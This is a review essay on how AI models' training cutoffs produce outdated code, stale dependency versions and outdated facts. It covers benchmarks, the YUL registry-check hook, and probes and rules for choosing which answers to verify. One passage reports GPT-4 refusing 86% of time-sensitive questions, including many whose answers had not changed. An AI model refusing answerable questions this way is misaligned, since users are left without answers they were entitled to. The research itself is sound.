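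*RustEvo^2* (2025) tests models on 588 changes in the programming language Rust. Scores fell as the time since a model's cutoff increased, which qualifies the claim that the cutoff doesn't matter. Models did worst on functions whose behaviour had changed, solving 38.0% of those tasks. *LibEvoBench* would count such a function as stable if its signature stayed the same.

The newest version isn't always the hardest. Rasyidi and Faiz (2026), in *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions*, asked 17 models to write code for three versions of Qiskit, a library for quantum computing, and ran the results. Four of the models were:

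| Model | Version 0.43 (April 2023) | Version 1.3 (November 2024) | Version 2.0 (March 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 43% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69% | 27% | 70% |
| Grok 4.20 | 59% | 51% | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 | 35% | 4% | 13% |

Llama 3.3's cutoff is December 2023, which can explain its low scores on the last two versions. The other three models have cutoffs after March 2025 and still did worst on the middle version. Rasyidi and Faiz suggest that the middle version falls between old and new ways of writing the same code. When they asked GPT-5.4 for version 1.3 code through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, 25% of the programs passed on version 1.3 but 69% passed on version 2.0, apparently because many of the calls were too new for version 1.3.

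The way the test counts failures may exaggerate the dip. A program that runs correctly but triggers a warning about an outdated function counts as a failure, and such warnings accounted for more than half of Claude Opus 4.7's failures across all versions. Version 1.3 still contains many functions that version 2.0 removed, so it probably triggers more of these warnings. But the tests don't check whether a program builds the right quantum circuit, so some of the programs that passed may be wrong.

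Giving a model the full documentation helps, but it doesn't solve the problem. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 mostly small, older models on 270 changes to Python libraries. With only a short note about the change, the models used the new function in about 75% of their programs, and 43% of those programs ran. Adding the full documentation, including the correct signature, raised the share that ran to 66%.

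### Testing without tools

*LibEvoBench* argues that testing models without tools still matters, even though programmers increasingly use them as agents that can open files, search the web and run code. It reasons that an agent writes hundreds of calls per file in one pass and looks something up only when it notices a gap in its knowledge. If an old call still runs, the agent has no reason to check it. In the paper's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a web search tool for 16,444 PyTorch questions and never used it. However, the instructions told the model to output only the missing code, which may have discouraged it from searching.

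Running the code lets a model correct many of its errors. In *GitChameleon 2.0*, GPT-4.1 solved 48.5% of the problems without help, 58.5% with documentation and 63.4% when it could see the error from a failed test and try again. But retrying works only if the call fails visibly.

A test by Vercel supports the researchers' point that agents often don't look things up. Vercel tested agents on recent Next.js functions that were missing from the models' training data. Without documentation, the agents passed 53% of the tests. Giving them documentation to open when needed made no difference, because in 56% of cases they never opened it. Telling them to read it raised the pass rate to 79%, and keeping an index of the documentation in the model's input at all times raised it to 100%. The test was probably small, since each pass rate matches a whole number of passes out of 19. Since version 16.2,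 Next.js has included its own documentation in each project so that agents can read the right version.

*Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour in GPT-5.6 Luna. In 24% of trials with a minimal prompt, the agent never opened the library. When it did search, it looked for function names it already expected, so it didn't use functions it could not recall. What an agent learned in training therefore affects what it looks up, as well as what it writes without looking.

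An agent's score on upgrading whole projects reflects other failures as well as outdated knowledge. *Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 203 real upgrades that required changes to a project's code, such as replacing `glob.sync` with `globSync`. The agents could read the libraries' documentation, but the best combination of agent and model completed only 100 of the upgrades. A common failure was to update some of the affected files and miss others, which an agent can do even if it knows the new function. Testing the same agent on the functions a project uses, once without tools and once in its normal setup, would show how much its tools make up for what the model doesn't know.

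## Checking the package versions a model chooses

The tests in the previous section give the model the version of a library that a project uses. In a new project, nobody has chosen a version, and a programmer who accepts generated code often accepts the model's choice too. An old version may install and run without errors, so nobody notices the problem until an attacker exploits a flaw that a later release had already fixed.

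### How a project declares its dependencies

Most software relies on packages that other people wrote. A project lists these packages, called its dependencies, in a manifest file, such as `requirements.txt` for Python or `package.json` for JavaScript. A program called a package manager reads the manifest and downloads the packages from a registry, a public server that stores every release. Python's registry is PyPI, and JavaScript's is npm.

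Each line of a manifest names a package and may limit which versions can be installed. A pin allows exactly one version. Python's package manager, pip, uses `==` for a pin, and pip's *Repeatable Installs* recommends pins to protect against bugs and incompatibilities in new releases. Pins also block the security fixes in those releases.

Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, call a dependency stale when its declaration does not resolve to the latest stable release of the package. These lines show how the definition works with the latest releases of autumn 2026:

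| Line in the manifest | Latest release | Stale? |
|---|---|---|
| `requests==2.31.0` | 2.34.2 | Yes |
| `requests>=2.31.0` | 2.34.2 | No, because it allows any later release |
| `pandas<3` | 3.0.6 | Yes, because it excludes version 3 |
| `pandas>=2` | 3.0.6 | No |

### How old the chosen versions are

PinTrace, the benchmark in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, measures which versions models pick when nobody specifies one. The researchers took 1,000 questions from 2020 to 2025 on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and asked ten models to solve them in Python. The questions cover 267 libraries and were sampled so that the most popular ones didn't dominate.

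Each model answered every question in two modes, once writing the version in a comment beside each import and once writing a separate `requirements.txt`. GPT-5.4 gave a version for 95% of libraries in comments but only 6% in `requirements.txt`. Across all ten models, the rates ranged from 27% to 95% in comments and from 6% to 59% in `requirements.txt`. A `requirements.txt` line with no version installs the latest release, so leaving the version out avoids staleness but makes the installation harder to repeat.

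About 11% of the libraries in the comment mode were given a version that did not exist on PyPI. Most of these versions were invented but followed the library's numbering style. For example, several models wrote `opencv-python` 4.8.0, when the real releases were 4.8.0.74 and 4.8.0.76.

To calculate a model's lag, the researchers found the median release date of the versions it wrote in comments and counted the months from then to the model's cutoff. The lags ran from 9 to 31 months:

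| Model | Cutoff used | Median release date of chosen versions | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | April 2024, the model's own answer | July 2023 | 9 months |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | About April 2024 | About 16 months |
| Qwen3-30B | December 2024, the model's own answer | May 2023 | 19 months |
| Qwen3-235B | December 2024, the model's own answer | March 2023 | 21 months |
| Qwen3.5 397B | January 2026, the model's own answer | June 2023 | 31 months |

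The median release dates are more reliable than the lags. Kimi K2.5 and the three Qwen models all favoured versions released between March and July 2023, so their lags differ mainly because their cutoffs do. The researchers got those four cutoffs by asking the models, a method that was off by almost three years for GPT-OSS-120B. Both ends of the 9-to-31-month range of lags therefore depend on doubtful cutoff dates.

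Other features of the test may lengthen the lag. Three quarters of the questions date from 2020 to 2022, and an old question may prompt a model to suggest an old version. A library that has published nothing for three years also adds to the lag, even if the model picked its latest release.

### Why the commonest version is an old one

A release collects mentions in tutorials, answers and manifests for as long as people use it. Suppose that people mention a library's current release 1,000 times a month and never mention the older ones. At a model's cutoff, the training text would contain these invented counts:

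| Release | Months as the latest release | Mentions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 24 | 24,000 | 63% |
| 2.0 | 12 | 12,000 | 32% |
| 3.0 | 2 so far | 2,000 | 5% |

A model that writes the most common version picks 1.0, which was replaced by a newer version 14 months ago. PinTrace would record a lag of 38 months, because it counts from a version's release, not its replacement. Any PinTrace lag therefore includes the time when the chosen version was still the newest.

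A later cutoff may not help. If 3.0 stays current for another year, it reaches 14,000 mentions but is still behind 1.0, so the model's choice is 26 months out of date instead of 14. This would explain how Qwen3.5 could have both the latest cutoff in the study and the longest lag. Old versions are probably even more common in real text, since people keep copying old manifests after a new release.

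The models' choices fit this account. When they gave a version for `requests`, a library for fetching web pages, they chose 2.31.0 75% of the time, although `requests` has more than 50 releases. For Django REST framework, they chose 3.14.0 73% of the time. Models from different companies favoured the same versions, which suggests a common cause in the public text they all learned from. However, the researchers did not count version mentions in any training data, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

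Six models also wrote NumPy 2.2.5, which came out in April 2025, though PinTrace lists their cutoffs as April 2024 to January 2025. The researchers think the models guessed the number from the pattern of earlier releases. But four of the six cutoffs came from asking the models, so those dates may be wrong and some of the models may have seen the release in training.

### Known vulnerabilities in the chosen versions

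Old versions are a security risk because people keep finding flaws in them, and attackers can learn from each published fix where the flaw was. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2015 finding by Cox and colleagues that systems with outdated dependencies were four times as likely to have security issues as up-to-date ones. Careless maintenance could cause both the outdated dependencies and the security issues, so the ratio doesn't measure the effect of old versions alone.

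In PinTrace's comment mode, each model chose at least one version with a known vulnerability in 37–56% of the 1,000 tasks. Of the vulnerable versions, 63–75% were rated high or critical in severity. For each model, 72–91% of the vulnerabilities were public before its cutoff, so its training text could have included the warnings.

These shares overstate the risk in ordinary code. The researchers used only libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability, and they did not check whether an attacker could exploit the flaws in the generated programs. When a model gave no version, they filled in the latest release as of February 2026 and counted it as the model's choice. The most common vulnerable version was Django 6.0.1, with 400 cases across the ten models, and it is newer than most of the models' training data.

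The rate is much lower in real projects. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined pull requests, or proposed code changes, in 2,807 popular repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub. When coding agents added or updated a dependency, they chose a version with an already publicly known vulnerability in 2.46% of cases, compared with 1.64% for human programmers. For 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices, a patched version already existed.

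The vulnerable versions that agents chose were also harder to fix. Moving to a patched release required a major upgrade, the kind most likely to break existing code, in 37% of the agents' cases and 13% of the human ones. Across all their changes, agents introduced 924 vulnerable dependencies and fixed 826, while people introduced 659 and fixed 1,975. The people and agents may have been working on different tasks, so the comparison doesn't prove that agents choose worse in the same situation.

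Twist and Zhang (2025) found in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* that agents added a new dependency in only 1.3% of 26,760 pull requests, and 75% of those specified a version.

### Where agents look versions up

Unlike a model answering from memory, an agent can look up the latest release in the package registry. Sharma and colleagues tested how often agents still end up with an outdated dependency. They took the ten most downloaded packages from each of six package systems and wrote a one-line task for each, such as setting up a Python project for heavy matrix computations. The tasks never mentioned a package or a manifest. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each attempted every task three times. The researchers excluded runs in which the agent didn't use the package.

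| Package system | Claude Opus 5.5, stale runs | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, stale runs |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions (automated workflows) | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |

The totals depend heavily on the mix of systems. Without GitHub Actions, the shares fall to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek.

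GitHub Actions runs jobs such as automatic tests whenever someone changes a project's code. A workflow file lists the steps, and each step names a package and a version, as in `actions/checkout@v4`. No install command can fill in the version, so both agents typed it from memory. They wrote `v4` when the latest release was 7.0.1. Classmethod's *Securely Pinning Action Versions in GitHub Actions* (2026) explains that a tag such as `v4` moves with each smaller release. This makes the mistake less serious than an exact pin would be, because the project still gets updates to version 4, although it never moves to version 7.

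For Python and JavaScript, the agents mostly ran commands such as `uv add` and `npm install`. These look up the latest release in the registry and write it into the manifest, so it doesn't matter how old the model's knowledge is. Go and Cargo have similar commands, and the Cargo runs with outdated versions came from agents that typed a version instead of running `cargo add`.

The two agents differed most clearly on Maven. Opus checked Maven Central, the Java registry, before writing the manifest in 24 of 30 runs, and DeepSeek did so in 14. Without a lookup, DeepSeek wrote version 5.11.4 of the testing library JUnit Jupiter in all three runs of one task, although the latest was 6.1.3. Looking up a version did not always help. DeepSeek twice used a search service whose index was out of date, and once it found the latest release of a database connector, 26.7.0, but chose 9.7.0 "for predictability".

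The zeros for Python and JavaScript would not hold for every task. In July 2026 the same group at KTH, a university in Stockholm, ran a pilot with 20 tasks in Claude Code. The agent sometimes wrote the manifest by hand, and it pinned `requests` 2.32.3 when the latest was 2.34.2. For React, a JavaScript library, it wrote `^18.3.1`, which allows later releases of version 18 but not version 19, then the current version. In addition, the npm result in the main study comes from only 17 valid runs.

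GitHub may close the largest gap in the table. Its security plan for Actions, published in March (GitHub, 2026), includes looking up dependencies through a command-line tool and storing the exact versions in the workflow file. An agent that used such a tool would no longer have to type a version from memory.

### Checking each declaration against the registry

Sharma and colleagues built YUL, a program that checks a dependency before an agent can save it. It runs as a hook, a command that the agent's software executes at a fixed point whether or not the model asks for it. The check works as follows:

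1. The agent tries to write a manifest or run an install command that names a version.
2. YUL reads every dependency in it and looks up the latest release in the registry.
3. If a version is old, a range excludes the latest release, or the package doesn't exist, YUL blocks the write and returns a message such as "numpy 1.26.4 → 2.5.4".
4. The agent tries again, and YUL checks the new version in the same way.

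With YUL installed, the agents again began with a stale version in 42 runs for Opus and 54 for DeepSeek. They ended on the latest release in 39 of the 42 Opus runs (93%) and 52 of the 54 DeepSeek runs (96%).

DeepSeek failed twice because it distrusted YUL's messages, which recommended releases newer than its training data. In 11 runs, its reasoning raised the possibility that the message was a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has hidden in text the agent reads. It eventually accepted the new version in most of these runs, but in one it concluded that "v7 doesn't exist". Opus never raised this possibility. Claude Code's standing instructions tell the model to treat messages from hooks as coming from the user, whereas OpenCode passed on YUL's message as an unexplained error.

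Two of Opus's three failures were in an unusual part of a Rust manifest that YUL could not read, and in the third the agent kept an older version on purpose. YUL also accepts `>=` ranges, but a lock file, which records the exact versions a project last installed, can still hold the project to an old release. The counts don't include these cases.

PinTrace tested whether written instructions can do the same job. The researchers added an instruction to avoid versions with known vulnerabilities, then in a separate test gave the model a safe version of each library. Where no release was free of known vulnerabilities, which was the case for about 9% of libraries, they mostly supplied the one with the fewest. The table shows the share of tasks with at least one vulnerable version:

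| Model | No instruction | Told to avoid vulnerable versions | Given a version for each library |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.2% | 44.0% | 10.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.5% | 54.8% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54.0% | 54.6% | 25.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51.7% | 49.9% | 27.6% |

The instruction lowered the share by at most 2.2 percentage points for any of the ten models and raised it for four. A model can't follow the instruction if it can't match a version number to its vulnerabilities. On a separate set of programming problems, supplying the versions also raised the share of programs that passed their tests by 24 to 39 points for nine of the ten models, but lowered it by 2 points for GPT-5.4.

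Both studies conclude that the model needs current information, but they don't show that instructions are useless for agents. PinTrace's models had no tools, so they couldn't look anything up when told to choose carefully. Sharma and colleagues suggest that an instruction to always run `cargo add` might prevent most of the stale Cargo runs, but they did not test it. One advantage of a hook is that it runs even when the model ignores its instructions.

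### When the newest version is the wrong one

YUL treats the latest release as the right answer, but some projects need an older one. Two of the agents' supposedly stale choices were deliberate. Both agents picked an old release of a Go package because later ones needed a newer version of Go than the machine had. For a project that had to run on Java 7, both usually chose an old Kotlin release that still supported it.

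PinTrace shows how much the results depend on the Python version. GPT-5.4's manifests mostly left out package versions, so they installed the newest releases. Its programs installed and passed an automatic check of their function calls in 92% of cases on Python 3.12, but in only 3% on Python 3.8, which many new releases no longer support. Old package versions can fail on newer Python versions. When DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote versions in comments, 91% of its programs passed on Python 3.10 but only 34% on Python 3.12, which dropped a component that many older packages need in order to install.

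Upgrading a package can also break the code that uses it, because a model that recalls an old version probably writes calls for that version too. Sharma and colleagues counted a run as corrected when it ended on the latest release, whether or not the program worked.

A new release can also be unsafe. In September 2025 an attacker stole the login of one npm maintainer and published malicious versions of chalk, debug and other packages with more than two billion combined weekly downloads. The versions were available for about two hours, according to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*. During that time, a check that required the latest release would have led agents to install malicious code.

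Many developers now wait before they accept a new release. Since July 2026, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, has by default waited three days before proposing a new release (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). Willison (2026) lists seven package managers that added or extended a similar setting between September 2025 and February 2026. If a project uses YUL and also sets a waiting period in its package manager, the two can conflict, because YUL calls for a release that the package manager blocks.

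Willison points out that waiting to update can delay a security fix while attackers are already using the flaw. Dependabot avoids this by proposing security updates immediately. GitHub acknowledges that waiting also doesn't stop an attacker who plants code that stays inactive for weeks. GitHub's evidence for a three-day wait is a review of 21 attacks, many of which the community caught within hours. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that most early adopters had chosen seven days, but did not measure whether waiting prevented any attacks.

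These objections apply to the target that YUL sets and leave the case for looking versions up intact. A wait of three or seven days is tiny beside a version that has been out of date for 14 months, as in the invented count above. The same registry lookup could apply a better rule: take the newest release that the project's software supports, that has no known vulnerability and that is at least three days old. Suppose that a model recalls version 4.2 of a package:

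| Release | Age | Known vulnerability | Works with the project's Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 20 months | Yes | Yes |
| 5.1 | 40 days | No | Yes |
| 5.2 | 1 day | No | Yes |
| 6.0 | 10 days | No | No |

YUL would select 6.0, which doesn't run on this project's Python, while the better rule selects 5.1. If someone then reports a vulnerability in 5.1 that 5.2 fixes, the project should skip the three-day wait and move to 5.2 at once. A project that must stay on an older version for some other reason can record the exception next to the pin, so that the check passes and later readers can see why.

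## Deciding which answers need checking

A program can look up every package version in a registry. Most other facts have no registry, so checking one means searching the web and reading the results. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both charge $10 per 1,000 searches, or 1 cent each. If an outdated answer costs a company $1 and a search always corrects it, checking saves money on average whenever the answer has more than a 1% chance of being outdated. But the search price leaves out the cost of processing the results, and the user has to wait for them.

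A language model is slightly less sure of outdated answers than of correct ones, but the difference is too small to pick them out reliably, so checking only the answers it is unsure of misses many outdated ones. Elbadry and colleagues tested this using entropy, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on one next word. A threshold at the 80th percentile of entropy missed 55% of stale recalls, the answers that were already out of date at the model's cutoff. Of all stale recalls, 31% had lower entropy than the median correct answer, compared with the 50% expected if the model were equally confident in both.

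### Comparing the gap with the expected duration

The simplest alternative compares the time m between the end of the model's training and the question with the time d for which a fact of this kind usually stays true. If m is longer than d, the system lowers its confidence in the answer. Zhang and Choi proposed this rule in 2023.

To predict d, they used BERT, a small language model from 2018. They turned each question and answer into a statement, added the word "lasting" and two blanks, and trained BERT to predict the missing duration. The training examples came from dated facts in Wikidata and from news sentences that mention a duration, such as a footballer's 12-month contract. About 65% of the predictions fell within three years of the true duration, compared with 11% for a baseline that always guessed the average. The mean error was still about eight years, so the remaining predictions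 must have been off by about 20 years on average.

BERT's output was a probability for each of 13 durations, which gives a gradual adjustment:

adjusted confidence = original confidence × P(d ≥ m)

If a system is 80% confident in an answer and the fact has a 25% chance of still being true after the three-year gap, the adjusted confidence is 20%.

Zhang and Choi applied this to two question-answering systems trained on 2018 data and tested them on the 2021 answers to the 322 questions described earlier. To measure expected calibration error, they sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and averaged the difference between each group's confidence and its accuracy, so a perfectly calibrated system would score zero.

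| System | No adjustment | Same reduction for every answer | Adjusted by predicted duration | Adjusted with the real changes known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, which answers from memory | 0.265 | 0.180 | 0.131 | 0.116 |
| DPR, which reads a 2018 copy of Wikipedia | 0.433 | 0.259 | 0.235 | 0.172 |

The adjustment roughly halved the error, but lowering every answer's confidence by the same amount achieved most of that reduction. The duration predictions accounted for a little over a third of T5's improvement and about an eighth of DPR's. They also did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one stayed at 77% for T5 and rose from 63% to 65% for DPR.

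The predictions were more useful for deciding when to look something up. Zhang and Choi let T5 answer from memory when the predicted chance that the fact had changed was below 50%, and otherwise used DPR with a 2021 copy of Wikipedia. This combination looked up only 46% of the questions and got 20.5% right, against 19.6% when DPR looked up every question, a difference of about three questions.

The rule doesn't account for how long a fact had already been true at the cutoff, so it can accept answers that are out of date. With an expected term of eight years for a governor of Pennsylvania, the rule would still have accepted Llama-2's answer, Tom Wolf, in early 2024, because the model's knowledge was less than two years old. But Wolf took office in January 2015, so his eight years ended in January 2023.

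Refusing to answer is a cruder option. When Zhang and Choi gave GPT-4 the same questions, along with its cutoff and the current date, it declined 86% of them, including 79% of those whose answers had not changed between 2018 and 2021.

### Telling changeable facts from fixed ones

Later work mostly replaced the predicted duration with a simpler distinction between facts that can change and facts that can't. *MULAN* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) looked for this distinction inside six models with seven billion weights each. It used 35 kinds of fact from Wikidata in three groups: those with one fixed answer, such as a birthplace; those with several fixed answers, such as the countries that border Chile; and those that can change, such as a team's head coach. The second group is a control for the number of answers, because a model that has read about two successive coaches has seen more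 than one answer to the same question, just as it has for Chile's neighbours.

All six models were least confident on changeable facts. For Llama 2, the average probability of the answer's first token was 0.55 for facts with one fixed answer, 0.41 for facts with several fixed answers and 0.28 for changeable facts. For the chat version, which is closer to what people use, the averages were 0.88, 0.83 and 0.79. It was nearly as confident on changeable facts as on the others, although its answers to those questions matched the correct ones much less well.

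The researchers then trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's internal activations. They trained it on three changeable and three fixed kinds of fact and tested it on kinds it had not seen. It was right 74–89% of the time, depending on the model and on which fixed group they used. A classifier that saw only the wording of the question templates was right 60–64% of the time.

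Changeable facts were also the easiest to update in four of the six models. The researchers put a false new fact in the prompt, introduced by "Imagine that", and asked about it. Falcon accepted the new answer for 61% of changeable facts, against 45% and 38% for the two fixed groups. The original LLaMA showed the opposite pattern, and some models had fewer than 200 test cases. The test didn't change the models' weights, so it measures how readily a model accepts a correction in its prompt and can't predict the effect of retraining.

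A classifier trained on Wikidata's categories may not work on real questions. Pletenev and colleagues tested one built on MuLan's approach, using questions from users of a chat assistant. Its F1 score was 0.34, while guessing scores 0.64. They blame assumptions in the data, such as treating a town's sister cities as permanent. Asking a capable model whether the answer changes over time worked much better, with GPT-4.1 scoring 0.81 and Llama 3.1 70B scoring 0.88. The best result, 0.91, came from a small classifier they trained on such questions.

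That classifier wrongly flagged fixed facts, such as the area of Liechtenstein, as changeable about twice as often as it made the opposite mistake. A false alarm leads to one unnecessary search. The opposite mistake, such as treating the number of books Stephen King has written as fixed, leaves an outdated answer unchecked. Some cases depend on other facts. For example, the number of books an author has written stops changing only after the author dies.

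### A probe for facts that have already changed

An operator may know that football clubs change coaches without knowing which clubs have done so since the cutoff. In 2026, Elbadry and colleagues built a probe meant to predict whether each fact has changed since the cutoff. They tested it on the six chat models and the questions described earlier.

The probe works as follows:

1. The model starts to answer a question.
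2. At the first meaningful token of the answer, the researchers copy the activations of one layer, a list of several thousand numbers.
3. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. A high score means that the fact has probably changed since the model's cutoff.

The probe learns its weights from facts whose histories the researchers already know. A penalty during training pushes most of the weights towards zero. For each model, the researchers used only the training facts to choose the layer and the penalty's strength.

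A probe like this can appear to detect change while using an easier clue. As one precaution, the researchers put all questions about the same fact in either the training set (80% of facts) or the test set (20%). Otherwise, the probe could memorise during training that a certain club had changed coach and repeat it in the test.

They also used only questions about years after the model's cutoff. Questions whose answers had changed since the cutoff were mostly about later years, so a probe trained on all years could score well just from the year in the question.

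The reported metric, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen changed fact gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose three changed facts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two unchanged ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The changed fact scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

| Model | Cutoff | AUROC, all years | AUROC, years after the cutoff |
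|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | September 2022 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-7B | September 2023 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | December 2023 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | June 2024 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-2-9B | June 2024 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-2-2B | June 2024 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

The restriction lowered every score, which suggests that the year had been raising them. The models with the latest cutoff had the three lowest scores, and that cutoff left the fewest changes for the probe to learn from.

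Eleven methods based on confidence, consistency or signs of a wrong answer averaged between 0.49 and 0.56 on the same task. These methods are meant to find uncertain or wrong answers, so the comparison only shows that they don't find changed facts. The researchers also trained probes for correctness and uncertainty, then removed the information those probes used from the model's activations. This changed the drift probe's AUROC by at most 0.002, so the drift probe isn't just another measure of the model's uncertainty.

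### Spending 200 checks on 1,000 answers

AUROC covers the whole ranking, but an operator with a limited budget only cares about the top. Elbadry and colleagues simulated a system that checks the 20% of answers with the highest scores. Applied to 1,000 answers, of which we assume 100 are outdated, their results give:

| How the system picks 200 answers | Outdated answers found | Missed | Checks per outdated answer found |
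|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 20 | 80 | 10.0 |
| Semantic entropy (how much repeated answers differ in meaning) | 24 | 76 | 8.3 |
| Probe for wrong answers | 29 | 71 | 6.9 |
| Entropy of the first token | 45 | 55 | 4.4 |
| Volatility rule | 49 | 51 | 4.1 |
| Drift probe | 63 | 37 | 3.2 |

The volatility rule uses only public records. It takes the rate ρ at which a fact changed before the cutoff and calculates the chance of at least one change by the year of the question:

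s = 1 − exp(−ρ × years since the cutoff)

This is one minus the constant-rate survival curve used earlier for half-lives. If a club changed coach six times in the 12 years before the cutoff, ρ is 0.5 per year, and s is 0.63 after two years.

First-token entropy did better in the simulation than its AUROC of 0.53 would suggest. AUROC covers every changed fact, including those for which the model invented an answer, while the simulation counts outdated answers.

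The simulation assumes that every check returns the right answer, but a real search often doesn't. In Kale's test, four models with web search got 61–71% of questions about recently changed facts right. At those rates, checking the 63 outdated answers would correct between 38 and 45 of them.

Elbadry and colleagues also report accuracy after checking of 76.5% with the probe, 73.0% with first-token entropy and 71.7% with random checks. These can't be shares of all the questions, because the random figure would then mean that the models got about 65% right without help, and none of the six got more than 23% of the full set right. The order of the methods is more informative than the percentages.

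The probe also requires access to a model's activations, so only the developer or someone with the published weights can use it. It must be trained on examples of facts that changed after the cutoff, and hardly any exist when a model is released. The volatility rule has neither problem and finds 49 of the 100, so it is the better starting point for most operators. Neither method is designed to catch invented answers about facts that have not changed, which were the largest group of errors in these models.

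### How a model could carry a sign of changes it never saw

A model's training data can't cover changes that happened after its cutoff, except in any newer text used for fine-tuning. If the model's activations predict those changes, something it learned earlier must correlate with them. The probe may be detecting the kinds of fact that change often, or facts that had changed shortly before the cutoff.

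Several of the researchers' tests bear on this:

- **Past rate of change.** On facts that had changed at least once before the cutoff, the probe's average AUROC was 0.905 and the volatility rule's was 0.709. The probe therefore picks up more than how often a fact used to change.
- **No earlier change.** For the 8% of questions about facts with no recorded change before the cutoff, the volatility rule can only guess. The probe still reached 0.777.
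- **New kinds of fact.** In an extension to 18 kinds of fact, the researchers trained the probe on 17 and tested it on the remaining one. The average AUROC was 0.821, compared with 0.882 when it had seen examples of every kind.
- **Old names.** The probe gave high scores when the model named a former office-holder and the fact had changed since the cutoff. It gave low scores when the model named a former office-holder but the current one had been in place since before the cutoff. It doesn't just react to old names.

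Another test is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers gave two models the same questions about facts that had changed between the two cutoffs, and the model with the earlier cutoff got the higher score in at least 97.5% of cases. They conclude that the signal is specific to each model. But each model has its own probe, trained on labels based on that model's cutoff, so the two probes can disagree even if the models contain the same information. One comparison also used 985 questions, although the held-out fifth for either model came to no more than about 400. Unless the researchers retrained the probes for this test, many of those questions had been in the training data.

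The probe also worked better on facts that people had written more about. The researchers counted how often each fact's office-holders appeared near a date in Dolma, a large open collection of training text. AUROC was 0.945 for the quarter of facts with the most dated mentions and 0.782 for the quarter with the fewest. Average scores began to rise for changes shortly before the cutoff, which suggests that the probe responds partly to how recent a change is.

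The most plausible explanation is that the activations contain something like a forecast. A model that has read a lot about a governor may have learned when the term ends, and one that has read about a struggling club may have learned that its coach is under pressure. The volatility rule doesn't use this information, or even the date the current office-holder took over. A better rule would add start dates, term limits and announced departures. If it matched the probe, operators wouldn't need to read activations.

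The six models are small, and the main results cover only four kinds of fact. The researchers list software interfaces, laws and medical guidelines as future work. Nobody has shown that the probe works on these subjects or on a leading model.

### Whether assistants search without being told to

Many commercial assistants decide for themselves whether to search. A user who asks "Who runs PayPal?" doesn't say that the answer may have changed, so the assistant has to recognise this.

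Older evidence suggests that assistants can tell, to some extent, which answers need checking. Pletenev and colleagues asked GPT-4o 400 questions through its website, half of them questions whose answers can change, and recorded when it searched. Its decisions to search correlated at 0.66 and 0.77 with two measures of whether the answer can change, one from human labels and one from their classifier. No measure of uncertainty correlated above 0.36. GPT-4o may have recognised the changeable questions itself or followed an instruction to search when asked them.

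Kale tested newer models on 288 questions whose answers had changed after their cutoffs. GPT-5 mini searched for 87.5% of them, Claude Haiku 4.5 for 91.0%, GPT-5 for 92.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 93.9%. None of the models answered any question correctly without searching. But the questions contained words such as "current", so the test can't show what happens when a question lacks such words.

A high search rate also doesn't prove that a model can tell when it needs to search. On a separate set of 783 questions with fixed answers from before the cutoff, GPT-5 mini searched for 78% and Haiku 4.5 for 87%, so Haiku's rate was only four points higher when a search was essential. Many searches on these older questions helped, since the models didn't know all the answers, but the models seemed to search more out of habit than because they judged that an answer might be out of date.

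Access to search also made the models overconfident, so their stated confidence was less reliable. When Kale asked them how sure they were of their answers to the fixed questions, their calibration error was 0.08–0.14 without search and 0.17–0.27 with it. A system that uses stated confidence to choose which answers to check should therefore ask for it with search turned off.

Models differ enormously in how often they search. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, sent the same 1,000 real user prompts to four models:

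| Model | Prompts that led to a search |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 |
| Grok 4.3 | 766 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 |

The operator's instructions explain only part of this difference. When o4-mini was given GPT-5.3-chat's search instructions, its searches fell from 634 to 478, still more than three times GPT-5.3-chat's 140.

More searching didn't always produce better answers. On the prompts where each model had chosen to search, the researchers compared factual accuracy with and without search, using a five-point scale. Without search, GPT-5.3-chat's rating fell from 3.50 to 2.81, while Claude's rose slightly from 3.29 to 3.41, so few of Claude's extra searches can have been necessary. But the prompts were ordinary conversations, so the study doesn't show how many time-sensitive questions GPT-5.3-chat missed.

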